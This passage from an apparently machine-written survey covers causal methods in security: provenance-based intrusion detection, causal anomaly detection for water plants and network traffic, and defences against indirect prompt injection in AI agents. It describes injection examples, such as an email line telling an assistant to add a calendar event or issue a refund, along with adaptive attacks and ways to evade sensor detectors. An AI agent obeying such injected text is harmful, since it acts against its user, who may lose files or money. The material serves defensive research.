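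LDX also tests a narrower range of changes than Halpern's definition of an actual cause allows. It changes each chosen value only slightly, usually by one. Suppose a program approves any payment above 20, and the request is for 50. Changing the request to 51 makes no difference, so LDX reports no dependence, although the program would have rejected a request for 10. Kwon and colleagues chose small changes because an output that many inputs could have produced reveals little about a secret. To find out whether an action caused harm, an investigator would need to replace the action with a harmless alternative.

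LDX also does not fully resolve overdetermination, because it changes all the chosen inputs at once. If either of two passwords would open an account, LDX can detect that the passwords matter together but does not separate their contributions.

Running every program twice takes a lot of computation, so *MCI* (Kwon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses LDX to build causal models of programs in advance. Investigators can then apply these models to ordinary audit logs without modifying the programs that produce the logs. The models might not cover an attack that makes a program behave in a way nobody tested.

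### How reliable are provenance-based detectors?

Most recent work on provenance graphs uses machine learning to find unusual behaviour, and its use of the word "causal" can be misleading. *Host Behavioral Consistency Modeling for Causal and Interpretable Intrusion Detection* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the type of each system call and treats large prediction errors as suspicious. Its detector keeps an alert only if a time-ordered chain of dependencies connects it to a possible entry point for an attacker, such as a network connection. It does not check whether the suspicious event would have happened without that entry point. *ORTHRUS* (2025) similarly finds unusual nodes and then reconstructs the attack's path from dependencies.

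| System | What it looks for | Does it test a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| BackTracker | Anything that could have affected a suspicious item | No |
| ORTHRUS, and Xu and colleagues' detector | Unusual behaviour and the dependencies around it | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' attack-tree models | Actions that caused the attacker's goal to succeed | Yes, in a model written by an expert |
| LDX | Inputs that change an output | Yes, by running the program |
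| MCI | Causal links between logged events | Indirectly, through earlier runs of LDX |

The detectors also perform much worse than their published scores suggest. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) re-implemented eight leading systems and concluded that they were not practical to deploy, even though recent studies had reported near-perfect results. *PIDSMaker* (2026), a shared framework for testing such systems, cites a study that could not reproduce many published results because code, data or important details were missing. Results can vary considerably with the random numbers used in training, but most studies report a single run.

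*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined the code of nine detectors. One, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 94% on a standard dataset, but only 7 of its 994 alarms were for items that its own labels marked as part of the attack. The 94% comes from a scoring rule that counts detections within two steps of a labelled item as correct.

Moon and colleagues also found that four of the nine implementations used the test's attack labels to choose a model or an alarm threshold, which nobody could do in a real deployment. They measured the effect on two of these detectors with a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many attacks a detector finds at different levels of precision. Without the test labels, the average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. One detector's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.42 on one dataset.

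Newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms but still miss much of each attack. On one dataset, Xu and colleagues' detector found 34 of 64 attack nodes with 60 false alarms, while the three older systems they tested raised between 2,400 and 252,000. On another dataset, it found 41 of 141 attack nodes.

Guerra and colleagues compared four learned detectors with a baseline that flags any process with a name or file path not seen during training. The baseline had the best F1 score on all four main datasets. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack processes found, and a perfect score is 1. The baseline's scores ranged only from 0.006 to 0.27. On one dataset, 88% of one learned detector's alarms were correct, but it found so few of the attack processes that its F1 score was 0.007. It could alert an analyst to an attack but would be little help in reconstructing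 it.

The most promising result for machine learning came from the dataset with the most complete descriptions of processes and files, where Guerra and colleagues' own detector reached an F1 score of 0.62 with a lowered alarm threshold, compared with 0.27 for the list. They chose that threshold by trying several on the test data, so 0.62 is a score the detector could achieve rather than one a company should expect. But an attacker can evade the list entirely by using only programs already on the computer.

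## Detecting attacks as departures from a learned causal model

An attacker who runs only familiar programs and produces only familiar sensor readings may still disturb the relationships between them. Some detectors therefore learn an equation for how each variable normally depends on its direct causes, and raise an alarm when a variable stops following its equation. Most of this work concerns industrial plants and network traffic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, found no validated structural causal model for their audit logs.

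### Many odd readings, one broken equation

Consider a water tank whose controller sets a valve and a pump once a minute, using the last reading from a level sensor. Normally, four equations hold:

- The valve is open if the previous level reading was below 50 cm.
- The inflow is 10 cm per minute if the valve is open, and 0 otherwise.
- The pump runs if the previous level reading was at least 30 cm.
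- The level reading is the previous reading plus the inflow, minus 5 cm if the pump is running.

The tank contains 60 cm of water when an attacker locks the sensor reading at 20 cm. The table shows the situation one minute later.

| Reading | Without the attack | With the attack | What the equation predicts during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | Closed | Open | Open |
| Inflow | 0 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
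| Pump | Running | Off | Off |
| Level | 55 cm | 20 cm | 20 + 10 = 30 cm |

The false level reading disturbs three other readings, but only the level reading violates its own equation. The real level is now 70 cm and will keep rising until the tank overflows.

A detector that picks the variable with the most extreme value as the source of an anomaly can pick the wrong one. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Y equals X plus random noise, and X and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X is 2 and the noise is 1, then Y is 3, or 2.1 standard deviations from its mean. Y looks slightly more unusual than X, although the noise added to X was ordinary. The paper proposes scoring how unexpected each variable's value is given the values of its causes.

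A real leak could break the same equation as a falsified sensor. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the anomaly spreads to the variables that depend on it, as a real change does and a false reading does not. Its method, CALI, looks for the explanation that needs the fewest separate faults. CALI cannot distinguish the two at a variable that affects nothing else, even with unlimited data. It also assumes that recorded values do not feed back into the system, which is false for the tank because the controller acts on the reading. To tell a leak from a false reading, the tank's operator would need a second level sensor or would have to inspect the tank in person.

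### From normal recordings to a source

A typical detector of this kind works in four steps:

1. **Learn the causal graph** from recordings of normal operation. Some algorithms remove an arrow between two variables if they become unrelated once others are taken into account. Others search for the graph that best balances accuracy and simplicity.
2. **Fit an equation** that predicts each variable from its causes.
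3. **Compare each new value with its prediction**, and divide the difference, called the residual, by its usual size. If the level equation is normally accurate to about 1 cm, the false reading in the table scores 10.
4. **Trace the alarm to its source.**

The graph is reliable only if its assumptions hold, such as the absence of hidden common causes. Recordings of normal operation are not enough to establish the equations.

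For the last step, Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, start from an outcome that a detector has already flagged. Its outlier score is −log P, where P is the probability of an outcome at least as extreme. They then divide this score among the variables:

1. Calculate each variable's noise term, the part of its value that its causes do not explain.
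2. Replace one variable's noise term with random draws from its normal range, and recalculate the probability of so extreme an outcome.
3. Take the logarithm of the factor by which the probability falls. This is the variable's contribution.
4. Continue until every noise term is random. Each variable's final share is the Shapley value of its contributions.

Suppose a tank overflows only if its valve sticks open and its pump fails. These faults are independent, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so an overflow has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and, with base-10 logarithms, a score of 4. If both faults are taken as given, the overflow is certain. Treating the valve as random lowers the overflow's probability to 1 in 1,000, so the valve contributes 3. Treating the pump as random too lowers it to 1 in 10,000, so the pump contributes 1. The opposite order gives the same contributions,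 so the valve accounts for 75% of the score.

Both faults are but-for causes of the overflow, so the but-for test does not rank them. This method ranks the rarer one higher. Budhathoki and colleagues compare it to Halpern and Hitchcock's graded causation, but it measures normality by frequency alone. An operator who regularly ignores a safety rule would therefore receive a small share, however serious the breach.

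Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations. It ranked the injected faults better than a baseline that picked the most extreme values. Its rankings got worse as up to 40% of the arrows were deleted, but they were never worse than the baseline's. The researchers warn against generalising from this, since badly wrong equations could worsen the rankings more.

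They also traced four extreme flows on an English river to its tributaries. Rain affects all the tributaries at once, which would have biased any equation learned from the data. They avoided this bias by assuming that the water measured upstream also arrives downstream. Under this assumption, the flow on 16 March 2019 came almost entirely from upstream peaks.

The calculation takes minutes for tens of variables and becomes intractable for many more unless the investigator samples the orders. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* that the method also relies on the fitted equations in extreme conditions, where there are few data to fit them. Feedback is a problem too. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, study linear systems with loops and can identify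 only a shortlist containing the true source and any of its direct causes that share a loop with it. In a system with the tank's loops, the shortlist for a faulty level reading would also include the inflow and the pump.

### A causal digital twin for water systems

A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside a physical system and uses its live data. Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, built one from a structural causal model. For each variable, they selected up to ten earlier readings that were informative about it, then removed those that added nothing once others were known. They used time order, physical rules and control logic to set the direction of the causal arrows. The alarm score is a weighted sum of all the variables' residuals, with more weight on variables that have many causes and effects.

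They tested the twin on recordings from three testbeds:

| Dataset | Variables | Attacks | Twin's F1 score | Best rival's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, a water treatment plant | 51 | 41 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| WADI, a water distribution network | 123 | 15 | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| HAI, an industrial control testbed | 78 | 28 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

The best competing method on each dataset was also causal, so the twin's lead over earlier causal work is small. Removing the twin's causal parts lowered its score on SWaT to 0.847, which is better evidence that those parts help.

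Homaei and colleagues report 74% fewer false alarms than correlation-based methods. However, their precision and recall figures for SWaT imply reductions of about 49% to 72% relative to the four non-causal baselines, and the figures for the other two datasets imply smaller reductions.

The twin ranked the true source of an attack first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for the best of three non-causal explanation methods. In one SWaT attack, which closely resembled the tank example, the attacker falsified the level sensor LIT101. The twin gave that sensor an effect of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for a valve and 0.28 for a pump. SHAP, a non-causal method, ranked a flow sensor first.

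The learned SWaT graph has 127 arrows. Of the arrows that Homaei and colleagues could check against known physical relationships, 90.8% were consistent. This check is partly circular, because they had also used physical rules to help orient the arrows. On simulated plants with known causes, the method found about 87% of the true arrows, but the simulated version of SWaT had only 45.

The twin also predicts that better sensor monitoring would have prevented 31 of the 41 SWaT attacks. The recordings cannot confirm this, because they do not show the same attacks with that defence in place.

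### Network traffic and other recent detectors

Do, Le and colleagues applied the same principle to network traffic in *Causal-IDS* (2026). They learned a graph of 12 connection features, such as duration and packets per second, and predicted each feature from its causes. In a denial-of-service attack, for example, the packet rate might be far higher than the connection's duration would normally produce.

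The detector was tested on about a million connections from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset, with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless traffic. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless connection, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-IDS with flexible equations | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0.407 |
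| Autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data | 0.67 | 28.4% | 0.402 |
| Causal-IDS with linear equations | 0.40 | Almost none | 0.000 |

At this threshold, the causal detector was hardly better than the autoencoder, and both missed about 71% of attacks. Nearly all of the difference in AUC must therefore come from thresholds that a busy security team may be unable to use because they produce more false alarms. The test also included the harmless connections used for training, so it does not show how many false alarms new traffic would cause.

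Some of the 12 features are related by arithmetic. For instance, packets per second is the number of packets divided by the duration. Treating such features as separate variables goes against Halpern and Hitchcock's advice on logically related events.

*XION* (2026) also scores residuals in network traffic, but it predicts each feature from its "neighbours" in a set of learned dependencies. If those neighbours include the feature's effects, a change in one effect can make the feature itself look anomalous.

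*CAAD* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses Granger causality, under which one variable causes another if the first variable's past values help to predict the second. This definition concerns prediction, not the effects of interventions. The detector combines a prediction-error score with an influence score, which measures how far each variable's influence on the predictions has shifted from normal. On SWaT, its F1 score was 0.962 with the influence score at full weight and 0.952 without it, so prediction errors accounted for nearly all of its performance there.

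### What the benchmark scores mean

F1 scores on these datasets depend heavily on how researchers count detections. Many use point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any point during it. Suppose a detector ignores the sensors and raises an alarm at random in 1% of seconds. If attacks last ten minutes each and take up 12% of the recording, roughly their share in SWaT, the detector's F1 score is about 0.02 without point adjustment and about 0.96 with it.

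For this reason, Wang and colleagues left out competing methods that depend on point-adjusted scores. Homaei and colleagues do not say whether they used point adjustment, so readers cannot judge how good their score of 0.944 is. They also say an earlier causal detector had no false alarms on SWaT, but their own comparison gives it a precision of only 93%.

Labels cause further problems. Suppose the attacker on the tank stops after five minutes. The level reading jumps from 20 cm to the true 110 cm, which breaks the level equation again. If the label ends with the attack, the resulting alarm counts as false, although an operator would want to know about the jump. In a case study by Wang and colleagues, prediction errors also stayed high after the labelled anomaly ended. Labels that mark only the time of an attack also cannot show whether a detector found the right source.

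Simple methods sometimes do as well as causal ones. On data from eBay's servers, CAAD had an F1 score of 0.362, while two classical methods, principal component analysis and nearest neighbours, scored 0.424 and 0.436. CAAD led by a wide margin on SWaT, where no rival scored above 0.324. But Wang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from an earlier publication and ran CAAD on only 30 of SWaT's 51 variables, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

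Suhr and colleagues compared several methods for finding the source of an anomaly. CALI, a causal method, did best on simulated data, even when it had to learn the graph. On data from a laboratory device built for testing causal methods, a non-causal method that combines an autoencoder with Shapley values matched CALI when the disturbances were strong, even though CALI had the true graph. With a learned graph, CALI did worse than the non-causal method. Effects in this device pass through at most two steps, so ignoring how they spread does little harm. The causal approach would probably help more in plants where disturbances travel further, if engineers can supply or correct the graph.

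### Legitimate changes and careful attackers

A broken equation shows that something has changed, but not that anyone did anything wrong. When Suhr and colleagues ran CALI on New York taxi records, two of its three clearest changes of mechanism were trips with a flat airport fare of $52, a legitimate exception to the usual relationship between distance and fare.

A plant's normal behaviour can also change. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors that use residuals, though not necessarily causal ones, on SWaT, WADI and HAI. They set each threshold to flag 1% of normal training data. On SWaT, four of the five then flagged about 80% of normal moments in the test recording, because normal behaviour had drifted from what the detectors had learned.

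Regularly updating a detector's model of normal behaviour can fix this, but it can also make the detector treat an attack as normal, particularly a long one such as the ten-hour attack in SWaT. On SWaT, updating reduced the AUC of the fifth detector, which had not drifted, from 0.887 to 0.518, close to chance. Across all detectors and datasets, the average AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with them. It rose to 0.809 when Shi and colleagues updated only the detectors whose residuals had stayed high for most of the recording. They chose those detectors after seeing the whole recording, which an operator watching a live plant cannot do.

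Homaei and colleagues simulated seasonal changes and ageing equipment, which lowered their twin's F1 score by 4% to 19%, and the score took up to about three hours to recover. A record of planned maintenance could help an operator decide whether to accept a new equation, but an attacker might time an attack to coincide with the maintenance.

Attackers can also keep each residual small. If the tank's level equation is normally accurate to within 1 cm, an attacker could shift the reading by an extra 0.5 cm every minute. No single residual would stand out, but after an hour the reading would be 30 cm wrong. Adding up residuals over time could reveal the bias, but the alarm would come later. The causal twin detected 83% of SWaT's stealthy attacks and 97% of attacks on a single point, but there were only six stealthy attacks. In simulations, *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its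 application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) also found that sources are hard to identify when the disturbance is smaller than the normal noise.

An attacker with a stolen operator account may not need to violate any of the model's equations. If the model treats operators' commands as exogenous, a command to open a valve produces the inflow and water level that the equations predict. Detecting this attack would require an equation for how operators normally choose commands, and those choices are much harder to predict than the water level in a tank.

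## Detecting tool calls driven by injected instructions

An attacker can issue commands through an AI agent without stealing an account. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing a user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email about an office picnic, and the email contains a line telling any AI assistant to add "Banana Day" to the calendar. If the agent mistakes this line for a request from its user, it will call the calendar tool. A real attacker might want the agent to forward private files or send money.

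Many defences inspect outside text for signs of an injection. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that such defences often fail on wordings they were not built to recognise. With no defence, 1.5% of attacks with a well-known wording succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, compared with 33% of attacks with a less familiar one. With a detector called PromptGuard, these rates were 1.4% and 20%. A low success rate for well-known attacks may therefore be due more to the model's own training than to the detector.

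He et al. propose asking what caused the agent's action instead of what the text contains. In an ordinary task, the user's request is the main reason for a tool call and outside text supplies facts such as dates and names, whereas in an injection the outside text drives the call. The tool call is the outcome to explain, and the user's request and each piece of outside text are its possible causes. The cause of a tool call is easier to test than the cause of a past breach, because a defender can query the model again before the call takes effect.

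### Removing one source at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each source supports a proposed action by removing it. Their system runs this leave-one-out test only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message, after reading untrusted text:

1. Calculate the probability that the model would produce this tool call, Y, given everything in its context, C.
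2. Remove the user's request and calculate the probability again. Do the same for each piece of untrusted text.
3. Calculate the support that each source X gives the call, where |Y| is the length of the call in tokens, the units of text that the model produces:

support of X = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|

4. Flag any untrusted text whose support exceeds the user's support minus a margin, τ. With τ = 0, this means any text that supports the call more than the user's request does.

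Here is the calculation for two calendar entries, with made-up probabilities and ten-token calls. In the first case, the user asked only for a summary. In the second, the user asked the agent to add the picnic to the calendar, and the agent took the date from the email.

| | "Banana Day" | Picnic |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with everything present | −2 | −1 |
| Without the user's request | −3 | −26 |
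| Without the email | −22 | −11 |
| Support from the user's request | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Support from the email | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Decision with τ = 0 | Flag the email | Allow the call |

After flagging a text, CausalArmor has a language model remove the instructions from it. It also blanks out the agent's later reasoning, in which the agent may already have accepted those instructions, and lets the agent choose again. Without this blanking, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities that the test requires, so a smaller model calculates them.

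Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack from 5.1% to 0.1%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 87% instead of 93%, and took 22% longer on them. In a harder test, where the attacker could follow the conversation and adapt, CausalArmor reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 4%.

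They also prove an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds:

T × M × e<sup>−(β + γ)</sup>

T is the number of steps in the task and M the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model favors the right action when the cleaned text is absent, and γ measures how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than any malicious one. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is 0.23%, but if β + γ falls to 3, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the cleaning works, so it cannot show that a particular cleaner is good enough.

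Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test "is not a full structural causal model". It is a graded but-for test that changes one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of two documents that each support the same action. They suggest that future work could test groups of sources together, using methods similar to the Shapley value.

### Weakening the commands but keeping the facts

Removing an email also removes the facts in it, such as the date of the picnic. AttriGuard tries to keep the facts and weaken only the text's power to direct the agent. For each step at which the agent proposes tool calls, it does the following:

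1. **Rewrite the outside text.** Structured data becomes ordinary sentences, and direct address becomes a report. For example, "Add Banana Day to the calendar" becomes "The text states that Banana Day should be added to the calendar." A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
2. **Ask the same model for its next step again**, with the rewritten text in place of the original and the agent's past actions unchanged.
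3. **Compare the calls.** A proposed call fails if the second run does not use the same tool. It passes if the tool and all the details match. If only the tool matches, a language model judges whether the proposed call fits the user's task.
4. **Run the calls that pass.** For each call that fails, return an empty result with a warning, and let the agent continue.

Ideally, this test would compare log-probabilities, as CausalArmor does. AttriGuard treats the model as a black box, so it instead checks whether the model still makes the call.

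The agent's past actions are held fixed because two unconstrained runs can diverge even if the email influenced neither. For example, one run might check the calendar before reading the email and the other afterwards, and their calls could then differ a few steps later. LDX keeps its two copies of a program synchronized for the same reason. In Halpern's definition, the agent's past actions serve as a witness set.

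AttriGuard accepts near matches because a model may word a message differently each time, even when it is doing the same thing. He and colleagues measured the effect of this and other design choices with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent:

| Version of AttriGuard | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 0% |
| Accepts only exact matches | 64.7% | 0% |
| Rewrites the structure of the text but not its direct address | 76.5% | 12.2% |
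| Lets the agent act on the rewritten text alone | 61.8% | 0% |

The last row shows why AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking. Rewriting can lose details the agent needs to do the task well.

### How well the tests stop attacks

In He and colleagues' main AgentDojo tests, AttriGuard stopped all static attacks (those fixed in advance) across four models. It reduced completion of ordinary tasks by about 3%, used about twice as many tokens, and made tasks take about three times as long. CaMeL, a system that plans the agent's actions without looking at outside data, stopped the same attacks but reduced task completion by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens.

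Static attacks are an easy test because a real attacker may know about the defence and keep trying. He et al. therefore gave an automated attacker a description of each defence, feedback on its decisions and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 29.5% |
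| PIGuard, a trained detector | 52.5% |
| MELON | 82.0% |

Allowing 500 attempts did not raise AttriGuard's figure above 6.6%, but that is only four tasks, so the margin of error runs from about 2% to 16%. AttriGuard also used a stricter setting here than in the main tests. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might behave differently.

All the successful attacks had goals that could pass for a step in the user's task, so the agent still made the call even when the outside text had little power to direct it. He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user hands the decision over entirely, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that other people can edit. Of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, they removed 62 that either involved such delegation or did not require a tool call. A causal test can show that the to-do list drove the action, but not whether the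 user would have approved of what somebody added to it.

As Kim and colleagues describe it, MELON reverses the test by checking what the agent would do without the user's request. If the agent would still take the same action, the outside text probably caused it.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of change. Each time a tool returns new text, the system can compare up to four versions of the agent's next step. Each version uses either the user's request or a question about whether the text is trying to direct the agent, together with either the original text or a cleaned copy. The system flags a possible injection if the agent no longer proposes the action when only the text is cleaned, and the question also reveals an instruction. It also checks for trends over three successive tool results, since an instruction may take effect several steps after the agent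 reads it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with the others on AgentDojo. The ranges below cover three models, and the results under attack are averages over three types of attack.

| Defence | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | False alarms on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
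| MELON | 1.0–1.9% | 28–41% | 14–24% |

AttriGuard and CausalArmor do much worse here than in their developers' own tests. The studies used different models and somewhat different sets of attacks, and each team found that its own system best balanced security and usefulness. AgentSentry did less well on longer tasks written to test it, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

### Influence is not authority

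These tests raise false alarms partly because they measure influence, and a tool's output can properly influence an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but does not give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the transfer, because the agent needs the account number. But the user chose Alice, and the tool's output has no authority to change the recipient.

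*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether this ordinary kind of influence looks like an attack. Its audit used 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case had two versions, with a necessary value, such as the account number, coming from the user's request in one and from a legitimate tool in the other. The agent's action and the user's permission were identical in both.

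They scored each action as its support from the user's request minus its support from untrusted text, so actions with lower scores look more like attacks. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they reconstructed its formula from the published description. They calculated the scores using two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

Moving the value from the user to the tool shifted the score towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. With Llama, the user's support fell by an average of 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75, for a total shift of 1.18. With Gemma, the total shift was 1.01. With a threshold of zero, moving the value changed the decision from allowing the action to flagging it in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

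The score contains some information about attacks. When Ahad and colleagues changed the recipient from Alice to an unauthorised person, Mallory, the average score fell further, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the harmless change in the source of the value had moved the score about twice as much. Thresholds that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

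In a structural causal model, the transfer to Alice requires both the user's request and the account number, so each is a but-for cause. Their relative influence depends on how much of the necessary information each supplies, not on permission. The equations for the unpatched server also left out permission.

The cases were constructed, so they do not show how often the problem arises in practice. But Ahad and colleagues found the same pattern in 25 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of the relevant decisions when the user supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up.

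### Why AttriGuard blocked the wrong actions but still helped

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on the 24 cases, with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. They ran its check 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones.

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the second run matched exactly | 70 (29.2%) | 138 (57.5%) |
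| Went to the language model that judges near matches | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by that judge | 112 (66.3% of those judged) | 86 (85.1% of those judged) |
| Blocked overall | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. In more than half of the unauthorised runs, the model proposed exactly the same call after AttriGuard had weakened the outside text, so the call passed without reaching the judge. The audit does not establish why the call stayed the same. The 95% interval for the overall difference of 10.8 percentage points includes zero, so the result does not show that AttriGuard generally blocks authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones.

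In live runs, however, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes. Ahad and colleagues gave an agent 14 AgentDojo tasks, again with conflicting outside text, and ran each task five times with the defence and five times without it. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it.

Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. The first test presented equal numbers of authorised and unauthorised actions and ended with AttriGuard's decision. In the live runs, the agent chose its own actions and could try something else after a block. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But it also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the user did not get the authorised result in any of those runs. The tests also used different tasks, and the live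 runs used only one fixed conflicting instruction.

In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a fault sometimes made it skip its check on calls that came after a block. It skipped 18 of 168 risky calls, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. A small fix restored the checks.

Other defences have the same problem. AgentWatcher applies written rules to the most influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 of each. A conflicting text could therefore stop the agent from doing what its user had asked, even if the agent had ignored the text.

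### Combining causal tests with permissions

Ahad and colleagues conclude that a defence should check authority separately from influence. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives one way to do this. An agent may use a risky tool only if two conditions hold:

- The information that the tool needs is available.
- Trusted sources have established the facts that authorise its use, such as a confirmed recipient.

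A tool can be necessary for the task and still fail the second condition. The authorising facts must come from verified data or an explicit act by the user. If the text of an email could establish them, an attacker could write the authorisation into the email.

Under this rule, the agent may send money to Alice if the user named her and a trusted bank record shows that the account is hers, even though the account number came from a tool. A transfer to Mallory breaks the rule because nobody authorised her as a recipient, regardless of how much the outside text influenced the transfer.

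Causal tests can help to catch attacks that permission checks miss. Permission to email Alice, for example, does not specify what the email may contain. In half of AgentSentry's long tasks, the attack left the authorised recipient unchanged but made the agent collect more information than the user had asked for. A permission check on the recipient alone would have allowed all of these attacks. They succeeded in 7 of 48 cases with AgentSentry's full method and in 43 of 48 when Zhang and colleagues turned off its trend analysis.

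Conversely, trusted records can help where causal tests fail. In a separate test of AgentSentry against attacks designed to evade it, 2 of the 19 attacks that worked without a defence still succeeded. Both gave the agent a false claim rather than an instruction. Removing instructions from a text cannot reveal that a claim in it is false, but comparing the claim with a trusted record might.

If an agent proposes an unexpected tool, *ActGuard* (2026) hides pieces of the agent's history one at a time to see which made that tool more likely. If the tool is expected, ActGuard traces details of the call, such as recipients and addresses, back to the outputs they came from. A permission rule could then determine whether each source was allowed to supply that detail.

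All of these rules require someone to decide what counts as authorised. This is easy when the user names a recipient but much harder when the user asks an agent to "deal with" an inbox.

### Reading an instruction inside the model

Developers with access to a model's internals can also look for injected instructions there. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (October 2026) studied whether a model represents a piece of text as an instruction or as data, and whether changing that representation changes what the model does.

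The first experiment used pairs of prompts containing the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", with instructions to execute it in one prompt and summarise it as a note in the other. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, distinguished the two with an AUC of about 0.92 on both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even when quotation marks were a misleading cue. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51, close to chance.

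The researchers then intervened on the language model's internal state. They took 100 pairs of requests, each with one request that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. In each pair, they copied the component of the state along the direction that separates instructions from data from one request to the other.

| Layers of Qwen 2.5 7B | Copying this component changed the choice of tool | Copying everything else changed it |
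|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | Never | Never |
| 18–22 | 82–98% of the time | 4–7% of the time |

The probe could distinguish instructions from data in earlier layers than those where copying this component had a strong effect. The probe observes the model's activations, whereas copying intervenes on them, which is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. The strong effect in later layers shows that the choice of tool is sensitive to this change, but it does not show that the model normally chooses tools in this way.

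The gap also appeared in tests with injected instructions. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, attacks against Qwen succeeded 34.6% of the time, and editing the state along the instruction-data direction barely changed that rate. To lower it, Yu and colleagues had to learn a different direction by comparing runs in which the agent followed an injection with runs in which it resisted. Editing along that direction reduced the rate to 21.2%.

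In another set of attack runs, editing the state this way just before the agent acted reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 31%, while editing it at a random position left the rate at 83%. Directions learned from one source of text, such as tool results, had little effect on attacks through another, such as the agent's stored memory. A fixed edit also failed against attacks that adapted to it. On Llama, these attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. A developer who can detect an injected instruction inside a model may therefore do better to respond by blocking the tool call from outside the model than by editing the model's state.

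## Finding the step that made an AI agent fail

If no defence stops a harmful tool call, the agent's developer has a failed run to explain. Failure attribution means naming the step that caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent that took it. Shah describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. Its run has four steps:

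1. It looks up the order.
2. It decides to give a refund.
3. It calls the refund tool.
4. It writes a polite confirmation.

The call at step 3 sends the money, but it only carries out the decision made at step 2, so step 2 is the one to fix.

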